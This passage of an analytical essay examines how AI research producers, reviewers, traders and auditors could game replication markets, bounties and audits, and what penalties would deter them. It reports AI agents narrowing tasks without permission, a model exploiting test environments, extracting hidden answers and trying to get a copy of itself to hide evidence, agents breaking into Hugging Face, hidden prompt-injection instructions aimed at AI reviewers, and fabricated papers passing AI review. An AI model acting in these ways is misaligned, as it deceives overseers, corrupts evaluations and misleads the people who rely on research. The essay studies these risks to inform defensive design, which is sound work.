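Vague wording has a similar effect. The producer of claim B could drop "by a quarter" and say only that the new reminder reduces missed appointments. SCORE's contract requires a significant effect in the same direction, so the producer gained nothing by stating the size. If the contract also tested the size of the effect, the vaguer claim would be much safer.

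A sponsor could pay for importance as well as replicability, but someone would have to judge each claim's importance, and producers could then write to impress that judge.

There is no direct evidence yet on what agents would claim if a sponsor paid them for replicability, but they do sometimes make their task easier. In 21 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues audited, the agent ran fewer experiments than required, chose an easier comparison or narrowed the objective without permission. The grading penalised this, so the agents were probably avoiding difficult work rather than trying to raise their score.

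A negative result can also be a safe choice, because if most new ideas fail, an agent that always reports failure will usually be right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them for negative results. The researchers saw this as diligence, but some of their collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too early was similar to gaming the score.

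### Persuading an AI reviewer

An AI producer may be able to persuade the checker without being right. According to figures in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), about 16,000 reviews at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 were flagged as entirely AI-generated, so a trick that works only on language models is worth trying for a producer.

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, using text that a language model would read but a person would not notice. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers on arXiv. Some of the instructions only asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. The true number of papers is probably higher, because the search relied on particular keywords and authors could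 have deleted the instructions before posting.

These cases involved human researchers and don't show whether the hidden instructions worked, but such instructions have worked in controlled tests. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* summarises experiments in which they raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses that AI reviewers reported. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that more recent models were still susceptible. A hidden instruction leaves evidence of intent in the file, unlike a rewrite that only makes a weak paper sound better.

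*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a paper with no research behind it could pass review. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers with invented results, using strategies such as exaggerating the improvement over earlier methods or comparing the new method only with weak ones. Three OpenAI models reviewed the papers. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers first had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, which accepted about 32 percent of submissions.

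The reviewers accepted 67 percent of the papers with exaggerated improvements when the pass mark matched the conference's acceptance rate, and 82 percent when it was slightly lower. Choosing weak comparisons was the least successful strategy, but 32 percent of those invented papers still passed the stricter mark, about the same rate at which the conference accepted real ones.

The reviewers did notice some problems. One model, o3, raised integrity concerns about 26 to 51 percent of the papers, depending on the strategy, but still gave passing scores to between a quarter and a half of those papers.

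Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't help much. The researchers mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real submissions and included this instruction in the review task. At least one reviewer then raised a concern about 86 percent of papers, up from 57 percent, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. When used to detect fabrication, o3 was right 67 percent of the time, catching 82 percent of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagging 45 percent of the real ones. The other two models did no better than chance.

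The 82 percent is an acceptance rate among AI reviewers, and no conference accepted these papers. The reviewers were 2025 models that saw only the manuscript. An auditor with the working record would quickly find that there were no experiments. On the other hand, the producer did not know how the reviewers worked and couldn't revise its papers in response to their scores. A producer allowed 20 attempts might have done much better.

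Later evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers inflated scores, agreed only weakly with people and failed to separate strong papers from weak ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers did better than the best human reviewers in some respects but had recurring weaknesses. The same paper cites a finding that language models seem to favour AI-written papers mostly because the models are lenient towards poor work in general. That leniency makes selection easier, because a producer needs fewer attempts to get a bad paper past the checker.

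### Agents that go after the score

All of this matters more because agents do try to exploit the way people score them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often did so. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

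METR's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's usual practice, the estimate is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest and most informative tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

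Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the model for finding the answer key. A sponsor who scores papers would face the same choice whenever an agent cheats on a claim that might be true anyway, and would first have to notice the cheating.

METR tested models on software tasks, and it believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But other evidence makes its results hard to dismiss as a quirk of one test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later concluded that they did so mainly to understand how the scoring worked. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also reports results from SciIntegrity-Bench, which gives agents research tasks designed to tempt them into misconduct. In 34.2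 percent of 231 runs, the agent failed or produced flawed work.

In their two case studies, however, Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the raw records of the model's calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a claim more convincing. Seven of 11 people had expected the agent to manipulate or cherry-pick its results. Two projects can't establish that this is typical, but they show that agents don't cheat at every opportunity.

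A falling rate of detected cheating would not necessarily be good news either. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it may worry more if future models misbehave less visibly, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

### What a check on new data would catch

Replication with new data is the strongest check against most of these methods. An effect found by trying 100 analyses on one clinic's records should disappear at another clinic. Persuasive writing, hidden instructions and invented results don't affect whether patients turn up.

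A producer can still get a false claim past the check by submitting enough of them. When an effect doesn't exist, a replication has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a significant result in the predicted direction. If a producer submits 20 false claims and the sponsor replicates them all, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. But each attempt requires a replication, and the failures are on record.

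The protection also covers only the claims that somebody replicates. If a sponsor replicates 1 percent of 1,000 false papers tuned to get high scores from a forecaster, the replications will expose about ten, and the other 990 will keep their scores.

Checking claims against new data doesn't discourage trivial claims, which will pass repeatedly. It also doesn't catch invented results that happen to be right, and an agent that knows hundreds of earlier trials could often guess correctly.

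The producer must also be unable to access the data until the claim is final. Data from appointments that patients haven't made yet meets this condition, but a hidden test set on the sponsor's server doesn't if an agent can break in and read it.

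## How can AI traders, auditors and bounty hunters corrupt the verdict?

A producer that can't get a weak paper past the checkers can try to become one of them. It can trade on its own claim, audit it under another name, or collect the bounty for an error it planted. Honest checkers can also reach a wrong verdict if they all make the same mistake.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Price manipulation means trading to move a price rather than to profit from the bet. A producer might buy shares in its own claim because a high confidence score brings more funding than the producer expects to lose on the bet.

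Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that trying to manipulate a market's price can backfire. Their model is an ordinary market plus a trader who wants the price to end near some target. If the other traders don't know the target, its average value doesn't affect prices, because they allow for the push they expect. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because the money the manipulator loses attracts traders who research the question.

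Suppose a claim has a 0.2 chance of replicating and trades at 0.5 with the market maker described earlier (b = 100). An informed trader who moves the price to 0.2 expects to make $19.3. If the producer first pushes the price up to 0.8, the same trader expects to make $83.2 by bringing it down to 0.2. The extra $63.9 comes from the producer, who expects to lose exactly that amount. Someone who won't read a paper carefully for less than $50 would therefore read this one only if they suspected manipulation.

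*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, separates two effects of manipulation. If everyone else's behaviour is fixed, a manipulator who buys raises the price. But averaged over everything a manipulator might want, the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate, because other traders prepare for it. The post adds that this is not an absolute guarantee. A commenter asked how an insider with real evidence could then prove that they weren't a manipulator. An honest producer could face the same problem. If traders discount every producer's purchases, they also discount those of a producer who has good reason to be confident.

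### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the argument in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), whose design is summarised in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011). Traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half learned one amount it would not pay and the rest learned the other, so together they had enough information to identify the payout. In some sessions, some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

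In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, manipulators tried to mislead onlookers by influencing an asset's prices. The onlookers saw only the prices and had to forecast the asset's value. The experimenters found no evidence that the onlookers' forecasts became less accurate.

Manipulators in both experiments paid for their own trading losses, and each could leave the expensive trades needed to move the price to the others. Deck and his co-authors ran an experiment without either restraint. Eight ordinary traders each received a signal that was right two times in three. In most rounds they faced one manipulator, who knew the answer and held a third of the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly a group of forecasters did.

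Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the traders' signals was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had extra cash. With manipulators, it was 0.02. Forecasters new to the experiment still followed the price. The experimenters ran only one session of each kind and deliberately favoured the manipulator, so the result is evidence that a market can fail completely, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

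A producer whose funding depends on its score has incentives closer to those in this last experiment. It would not need to be rich, either. If the only other traders are two people with $25 each, a producer with $25 has a third of the money. Deck and colleagues also found that unfilled offers to buy and sell stayed informative when prices did not, but a market run by an automated market maker has no such offers.

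Suspicion of manipulation can also do damage, even when nobody has manipulated the market. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, managers made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation, because they stopped relying on prices that were still informative.

### Pushing the price in 817 real markets

In laboratory markets, students trade for a couple of hours on abstract questions. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) gathered field evidence for *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by placing bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet play money on politics, sport, AI and much else. During the experiment, users could turn their winnings into charitable donations. The researchers randomly chose whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. No price change cost them more than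 the equivalent of $2.

The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down started at ten points and fell to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. More than half of the distortion lasted two months, even though bots looking for mispriced markets already did a large part of the trading.

Earlier field evidence was more reassuring. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on horses and then cancelled them, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But racegoers have seen many similar races and get the result the same afternoon.

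Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the push's persistence partly to learning. If traders treat the price as evidence, a push changes what they believe and gives them less reason to reverse it. Even in a simulation where 11 traders ignored the price, they undid only about 40 percent of the push because each had limited money and disliked risk. A five-point push is also small enough to look plausible, and a much larger one might have met more resistance.

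Markets with more traders were harder to move. In the half with more traders, prices recovered by 33 percent in a week, compared with 17 percent in the other half. When the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, they recovered by 47 percent rather than 23, perhaps because traders could compare the two estimates. (Both differences just miss conventional significance, and the researchers didn't assign these features at random.)

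A follow-up used 110 markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars. The researchers moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72, and tracked them for about a week. Other traders reversed a substantial part of the shift, but average prices stayed higher in the markets where the researchers had pushed them up.

These results contradict the common claim that traders quickly undo manipulation. They don't directly refute Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders expect manipulators and gather more information because of them, since Manifold's users had no particular reason to expect two economists to make random bets.

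### Markets on papers that nobody has read

Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders who can find out whether a claim is sound and have enough money to act on what they learn. These traders also need a real prospect that someone will settle the bet. A market on one of several thousand AI-generated papers may lack all of these.

The Manifold markets that had finished by July 2024 averaged 136 trades each, while SCORE's Replication Markets project had fewer than six per claim in its first round. Traders would also be short of money. Lowering the price in the example from 0.8 to 0.2 costs $138.60, and a trader with $25 could lower it only to about 0.62.

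If the sponsor replicates 1 percent of claims at random and refunds the other bets, the informed trader's expected profit falls from $83.2 to $0.83, and the producer's expected loss falls from $63.9 to about $0.64. If the sponsor pays producers $1,000 times the confidence score, a producer who pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.8 receives another $300. Scaling up the payouts restores the incentives on average, but the informed trader would then have to stake $13,863.

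AI traders might solve part of this. Few people would read a paper to earn 83 cents, but an AI trader that can read one for ten cents would. Manipulation could then attract traders who correct the price even in a tiny market, much as Hanson and Oprea predict. But the AI trader has to notice what is wrong with the paper, and the producer may be able to test this beforehand on a copy of the same model. If the model misses the flaw, a hundred traders running on it would leave the price where the producer put it.

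### Betting against one's own paper

A producer can also profit from a claim that fails. Suppose it plants an error in the analysis of text-message reminders, and the paper looks good enough that "will replicate" shares trade at 0.8. The producer buys "will not replicate" shares until the price of "will replicate" shares falls to 0.1, which costs $208. If the replication fails, the producer's shares pay $358, for a profit of about $150.

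This works badly if the sponsor replicates few claims, because the bet will probably end in a refund. An error bounty is more convenient, since it pays as soon as somebody confirms the error. The producer releases the paper, and then an accomplice, or the producer using a second account, reports the mistake and collects the $1,000 bounty.

A deposit doesn't deter this scheme, because the accomplice knows the report is right and gets the deposit back with the bounty. An honest hunter may read ten papers before finding an error, so this producer would earn more per hour than the people the bounty is meant to attract.

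AI agents make plenty of real mistakes, so a producer can collect a bounty on its own paper without planting an error. It can leave in a mistake it notices before publication and claim the bounty later. The paper would look just like the careless work that auditors already find in most AI-generated papers, so proving intent would be very difficult. The main risk to the producer is having a refuted paper under its name, which matters only if it has a reputation to lose.

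Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets where institutions sell their negative results so that others don't repeat failed experiments. They warn that someone could record a false failure to steer competitors away from a promising idea, or produce large numbers of meaningless failures to collect the fees. These schemes, like the planted error, are conjecture because hardly any such markets or bounties for AI-generated research exist yet.

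### Betting on a replication one can influence

A trader with influence over the resolver can corrupt the verdict more easily than the producer can, because making a true claim fail is simple. Suppose the replication at the second clinic has a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect of reminders. If someone there leaves half the reminders unsent, the measured effect halves, and the chance of detecting it falls to about 37 percent. A share bought for ten cents that pays $1 if the replication fails is then worth about 63 cents.

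Making a false claim pass is harder than making a true one fail. If reminders do nothing, even a sloppy trial of them has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing, so a trader who wants success usually has to bias the trial or invent data. The main danger is therefore that a corrupt resolver can make true claims fail, which will look like ordinary incompetence. SCORE's teams had their designs reviewed in advance, but reviewing a design doesn't show whether anybody sent the messages.

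If the resolver is an AI agent, a trader could try to influence it through the files it reads, just as some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The trader might also operate the resolver through another company.

### One operator, a hundred accounts

Many of these schemes need a second identity. In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent participants. Tomašev and colleagues describe coordinated swarms of agents that could inflate the apparent priority of an idea in a scientific market. They note that giving AI agents a lasting identity is still an open problem, because an agent can be copied, create further agents or modify the software around it.

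How much influence an operator gains by using many accounts depends on how the sponsor combines their input. Under the logarithmic rule, a price depends on the total number of shares that traders hold, so $100 split among 100 accounts moves it exactly as far as $100 in one. If the sponsor averages opinions instead, each extra account gives the operator more weight. For example, if three honest readers give a claim a 0.2 chance of replicating and an operator enters 0.9 from seven accounts, the average is 0.69.

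Sponsors also often give each participant money to trade with. Chakravorti and colleagues gave each person $25 per market and required at least three trades before paying out. They recruited real researchers, but in an open market with the same rules, an operator with 20 accounts would start with $500 of the sponsor's money. Half the accounts could buy shares on one side, and the other half could buy the same number on the other. The operator would get the whole $500 back whatever the replication found, without reading the paper. Multiple accounts also defeat limits on papers or reports per person, as they did cURL's bans.

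Fake accounts can also make one buyer look like a crowd. Suppose an operator spends $51.10 through ten accounts to raise a price from 0.5 to 0.7. Other traders see ten buyers, conclude that the claim must be good and push the price to 0.8. The operator then sells everything for $61.10 and keeps the $10 profit whether or not the claim replicates. The profit depends on other traders following. On Manifold, traders pushed prices back on average, which would have left the operator with a loss, but they were responding to a single bet, not to what looked like ten buyers.

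### When a hundred agents count as two

Sybil accounts are not independent.100 agents that belong to 100 honest companies may not be independent either, if they use the same model or learned from the same text.

Suppose n agents each forecast whether a claim will replicate. Their errors have the same variance, s², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

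s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

If m fully independent agents averaged their forecasts, the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

For 100 agents whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5, the effective number of independent agents (m) is 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

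| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If each human were as accurate as each agent, ten human readers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would provide more information than 1,000 agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Unanimous verdicts are particularly misleading when auditors' errors are correlated. Suppose five AI auditors each wrongly approve 20 percent of flawed papers. If they err independently, all five will approve about one flawed paper in 3,000. Suppose instead that they effectively share one judgement on half of flawed papers and judge the rest independently, which gives a correlation of 0.5. All five will then approve about one flawed paper in ten.

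Language models seem to share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, random picks among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across developers. Buying agents from several companies may therefore help less than hoped.

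The r in the formula is a different quantity from the 60 percent. To estimate r, a sponsor has to know how often two auditors miss the same flawed papers. If each misses 20 percent of the flawed papers, independent auditors would both miss 4 percent, and auditors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 12 percent. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap for a large set of AI-generated papers with known errors.

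Shared training can cause this problem even without a language model. The programs in Chakravorti and colleagues' markets all drew on the same 402 past replications, of which 252 came from psychology and only five from education. If the sponsor added more programs trained on the same replications, the market would gain no new information about education.

People who consult the same AI can also lose their independence. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but worsened the group's judgement. They also cite evidence that a "crowd" of language models can match or approach a human crowd's forecasting accuracy. A group with correlated errors can still be accurate if its members are good enough, but its size is a poor guide to how much to trust it.

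### Judges that prefer familiar work

The problem gets worse when the producer uses the same model as the checkers. If the model makes an error while writing a paper, it may also be likely to miss that error while checking the paper.

Models can also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to compare summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

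These were laboratory tests on short tasks with models that are now old. In the audit of 135 AI-written papers, GPT-6 Astra judged its own work among others', and a rival company's model broadly confirmed the ranking, so favouritism doesn't always change the result. In a replication market, though, even a small preference could do harm. If most traders use one popular model and overrate its papers by five points, producers who use that model will get higher scores for work of the same quality, and others will have a reason to switch to it. Switching would make the errors of producers and checkers even more alike.

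### Can trading agents collude without agreeing to?

Tomašev and colleagues define collusion as secret cooperation by some agents for their own gain at the expense of the rest or of the rules. Simple trading programs can reach much the same result without a secret agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a financial market whose informed traders were reinforcement-learning programs, which adjust their behaviour according to the profit it brings. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high and left prices less informative.

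The researchers found two ways for this to happen. In some markets, the programs learned to hold back as long as the price suggested that the others were doing the same, and to trade aggressively when it suggested otherwise. In noisier markets, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck tended to abandon the strategy for good. Since all the programs learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

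The first kind of restraint would probably do less harm in a replication market with a logarithmic market maker, where the traders' combined expected profit is highest when the closing price matches their best joint estimate. A cartel that pooled its information would therefore still want the market to close at that estimate, unless it also had a stake in the paper or could mislead outside traders before the close.

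The second kind seems more worrying for auditors. Suppose a sponsor trains AI auditors by penalising false alarms, and one auditor loses a large payment over a disputed report. It may stop reporting that kind of error. If every auditor learns from the same penalties, none will report it, and the sponsor will see unanimous approval. This extends the simulation's result to a different job, and no experiment appears to have tested it.

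Agents built on language models could also cooperate deliberately, because they can exchange messages and recognise copies of themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol has reportedly tried more than once to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, which suggests that at least one model will attempt this. These reports don't show that the copies would succeed, or that agents run by competing companies would help each other.

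### Human checkers do this too

People did nearly everything described here long before AI. American politicians have bet on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger. Friends can review one another's papers, and a graduate student may hesitate to criticise a famous professor. Human traders also share errors. Optimism inflated prices in both the early replication markets and the Hong Kong ones, and adding more traders with the same bias would not have removed it.

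Some of the differences are large but only of degree. In a human conspiracy of 100 people, everyone has to stay quiet, and any of them might confess or demand a bigger share. One person can start 100 AI agents in a few minutes, run each for a few cents and delete them afterwards. A human who manipulates a thousand markets has to visit each one, while a program can manipulate them all in the last seconds before trading closes, when nobody has time to respond.

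A less familiar problem is that copies of a model have the same training, so their answers differ only because of chance, their instructions or the material they are given. Human reviewers may have read the same textbooks, but they have also worked in different laboratories and made different mistakes. Telling one copy to be a statistician and another to be a physician may change their questions, but it doesn't give either one training that the other lacks.

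Copying also helps the sponsor. Over a weekend, a sponsor can give an AI auditor 1,000 papers with known errors and get a fresh reading each time, then test another model on the same papers and count the errors both missed. No one could expect this of a single human reviewer.

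## Which designs make gaming cost more than it gains?

A sponsor can make gaming less attractive by checking more claims, catching more of the false ones it checks, or penalizing those it catches more heavily. The most developed plan for doing all three is a September 2026 proposal by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which combines a forecasting market with audits and replication bounties. The plan is untested, and they present it as their personal view rather than the company's.

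### From prompt to royalty

Suppose an AI agent proposes that a new compound will kill a certain bacterium. The idea would pass through four stages:

1. The agent publishes a hash of its prompt, background material and experimental plan, which proves that the idea existed by that date.
2. Other AI agents bet computing credits on whether the idea is sound and practical, and their bets set its price.
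3. A laboratory buys some or all of the rights to the idea, in the form of a digital token, and runs the experiment.
4. If the experiment succeeds, a program automatically pays royalties to whoever had the idea.

Once a published finding earns money, the program holds back part of the revenue and offers an independent laboratory a bounty for repeating the experiment. The producer receives the withheld share only if the replication succeeds. The system picks auditors at random and doesn't tell them whose work they are checking. Each auditor files a sealed verdict before seeing anyone else's.

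Staking requires an institution or agent to deposit money or credits, which it forfeits if an audit finds misconduct. To stop one operator from posing as many, Tomašev and colleagues propose verifying the institution behind each agent, giving more weight to agents with good records, and monitoring the market for signs of collusion. This would be easier if agents had persistent identities, but how to provide them is still an open problem.

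They expect these penalties to make collusion "highly unlikely, and economically unjustified". Whether the penalties do so depends on how often auditors check a claim, how many frauds they catch and how much a stake is worth. The proposal gives no figures for any of these.

### What the forecasting stage rests on

For the second stage, Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sarah Rajtmajer and others as evidence that AI agents with distinct "epistemic personas" can debate published research and accurately predict whether it will replicate.

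The programs in that line of work had no personas and did not debate. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) describes a market of trading bots that, like those in Chakravorti and colleagues' experiment, assess a paper by features such as its p-values and sample size. According to Penn State's *Scientists tap AI betting agents to help solve research reproducibility concerns*, the market scored only about 68 of 192 papers with known replication results, and roughly 90 percent of those scores were correct. Tossing a coin for the other 124 would have brought overall accuracy to about 64 percent.

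SCORE later tested a similar market from the same Penn State group, and the Center for Open Science did not find it consistently effective. The citation relies on an early success that its lead researcher, Rajtmajer, has since qualified, because she also led the team that published this later result.

In *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* (2026), Brian Nosek told Hannah Brown that SCORE's systems used the leading methods of 2019, before language models were in public use. Their failure therefore doesn't show that today's agents would do badly. But the newer evidence is mixed, since seven of 15 teams in the latest round of the Center for Open Science's contest did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5.

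The second stage would also be a harder test, because agents in the proposed market would judge ideas that nobody had tried, whereas forecasters in SCORE judged completed studies with results they could read.

### The case for checking directly

Eight of SCORE's leaders, including Nosek and Rajtmajer, drew a different lesson from the programme in their commentary, *Reimagining and diversifying assessment of the credibility of research findings* (Nosek, Aczel and colleagues, 2026). As the title suggests, they want science to assess credibility in more than one way.

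*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies behind the commentary, shows why. It compared the results of SCORE's different checks on human-written papers. The three correlations among reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. One of these is probably inaccurate, because the team chose papers for robustness tests partly according to whether they had reproduced. Human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of 0.23 with actual replication, and other possible signs of credibility were even less closely related to the three checks.

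The Center for Open Science concludes from these results that there are unlikely to be any "broadly applicable shortcuts" to establishing whether research is valid and reliable. Nosek told the University of Virginia that you can't judge from any single number whether to trust a finding. Tim Errington, his co-author on the commentary, said that in some ways the hard work begins after a discovery, because verifying it takes so much effort.

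If that is right, a sponsor with limited money should spend it on reruns, reanalyses and replications before trying to improve a market price. The leaders don't go quite that far. Nosek told Brown that even imperfect indicators could help direct attention and resources, and he thinks machines may yet outperform people at forecasting replication. The Center for Open Science still considers scalable methods urgent because scientific output is growing quickly.

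Nosek also warned against treating good practices as a checklist that every study must satisfy, because almost no research would qualify. Almost no AI-generated research would qualify either, since 128 of the 135 submissions that Lee and colleagues audited had missing or inadequate files. Nosek's priority is to make the whole research process visible, from plans and data to code and evaluation.

Both camps therefore agree that someone has to check claims directly. They disagree about how far a market price can guide or replace those checks, which is easier to see when we consider a budget.

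### How large does the penalty have to be?

Suppose a producer gains g if a false claim goes unnoticed. An auditor checks the claim with probability a and, if it does, detects the fault with probability s. The chance of detection is therefore as. If the auditor detects the fault, the producer loses the gain and also pays a penalty L. The producer's average profit is

(1 − as)g − asL,

which is zero or less when

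L/g ≥ (1 − as)/(as).

Suppose a sponsor has $100,000 to check 1,000 papers. Rerunning all the code at $50 per paper costs $50,000. The other $50,000 pays for 25 in-depth audits at $2,000 each, so the chance that a paper is audited, a, is 0.025. If an audit detects 80 percent of false claims (s = 0.8), the chance of catching a false claim is a × s = 0.02, and the penalty must be at least 0.98/0.02 = 49 times the gain. A producer who stands to gain $1,000 must therefore risk losing at least $49,000.

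The table compares other ways to spend the same money. It covers faults that only an audit in depth can detect.

| How the sponsor spends $100,000 | Random audits | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Audits only | 50 | 24 times the gain |
| Reruns and random audits | 25 | 49 times |
| Reruns, random audits and $10,000 for human-run replications | 20 | 61.5 times |
| Reruns, with half the audits on papers the market doubts | 12.5 on average | 99 times, for a producer who can fool the market |

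The reruns roughly double the required penalty, but they cover every paper. If reruns detect 90 percent of papers whose code doesn't produce the reported numbers, a penalty of one-ninth of the gain is enough to deter this misreporting. Because the fault is so easy to detect, leaving it to 50 random audits would be wasteful.

### Letting the market choose the audits

Relying on a forecast has the drawback shown in the last row of the table, but it helps audits detect more false papers. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 papers are false, and the market flags 100 as doubtful, 60 of which are false. If the sponsor chooses papers for all 25 audits at random, it detects six false papers on average. If it uses half of the audits on the doubtful group and the rest at random, it detects nine.

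But producers will learn what traders distrust. Once they can keep all their false papers out of the doubtful group, half the audits find nothing and the other half detect about three of them. Their papers then have only a 1.25 percent chance of an audit, so the required penalty rises to 99 times the gain. A careless producer whose paper lands in the doubtful group has about a 14 percent chance of an audit, so a penalty of about eight times the gain would be enough.

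Targeted audits therefore catch carelessness well but do little to deter skilled gaming. Most faults in AI-generated papers so far look more like carelessness, which is a reason for some targeting now. Skilled gaming could quickly become more common if producers start training agents on the market's prices.

The markets also cost the sponsor money. At the average of $19.30 per claim from the earlier example, a thousand markets would cost $19,300, nearly as much as ten audits.

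### Holding back the reward

A penalty of 49 times the gain is hard to collect, so it helps to reduce the gain. Under the replication escrow that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a producer collects the withheld money only after passing a check. If the escrow held the entire gain and the check detected 80 percent of false claims, *a* would be 1 and the required penalty would fall to a quarter of the gain.

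A sponsor that can't afford to check every claim could pay by lottery. Instead of paying $1,000 for each of 1,000 papers, it audits 25 and pays $40,000 for each one that passes. If a false claim has a 0.2 chance of passing an audit, it earns an average of 0.025 × 0.2 × $40,000 = $200, and a $10,000 penalty for failing is enough to cancel that. However, 39 out of 40 honest producers receive nothing. Escrow also covers only money that the sponsor controls, and a producer may gain more from a job offer or a rising share price.

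Paying for honest failures works in a similar way. If the producer can get half of g by reporting that the idea didn't work, a false claim has to earn more than that to be worth making. The required penalty on the original budget falls from 49 to 24 times the gain. Since such payments also encourage people to produce meaningless failures, Tomašev and colleagues would require anyone who sells negative results to put up a stake.

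The reason for a penalty matters as much as its size. Only 49 percent of the human-written papers that SCORE tested replicated successfully, and some of the failures were probably true claims that failed by chance. A sponsor that seized a stake after every failed replication would punish honest researchers and encourage trivial claims. It would be fairer to withhold the bonus after a failed replication and seize the stake only when an audit can demonstrate misconduct, such as reporting an experiment that never took place.

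### Penalties for people who did nothing wrong

The deterrence condition leaves out false accusations. Suppose an auditor wrongly accuses a share f of the sound papers it examines. An honest producer then loses afL on average. With the smallest penalty that deters cheating, this is

f(1 − as)g/s,

or roughly f/s times the gain. More audits barely change the figure, because the penalty falls as the audit rate rises. Only a more accurate auditor lowers it by much.

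AI auditors are much more accurate when they have access to the working record. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites figures from Luo and colleagues that are newer than those in their 2025 paper. Accuracy was 53.7 percent from the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent with the working record. If the auditor is equally accurate on sound and faulty papers, an honest producer with $1,000 at stake loses an average of about $850 when the auditor has only the manuscript and $220 when it has the record. Few honest people would take part if the auditor had only the manuscript.

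A second, independent check before the sponsor takes anyone's money would help a lot, and only accused producers would need one. If the second check overturned 19 of every 20 false accusations and upheld the true ones, the $220 would fall to about $11.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) proposes a way to measure how well auditors detect errors. In its benchmark, the same AI auditor receives 50 claims from each of several research agents, along with that agent's records, and tries to identify the corrupted claims. In a companion experiment, one group of machine-learning researchers receives a corrupted AI-generated report and audit agents to question, while another group searches the code without AI tools. This comparison is useful because the AI-assisted teams in Brodeur and colleagues' study found fewer major errors than people working without AI.

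### Who feels the penalty?

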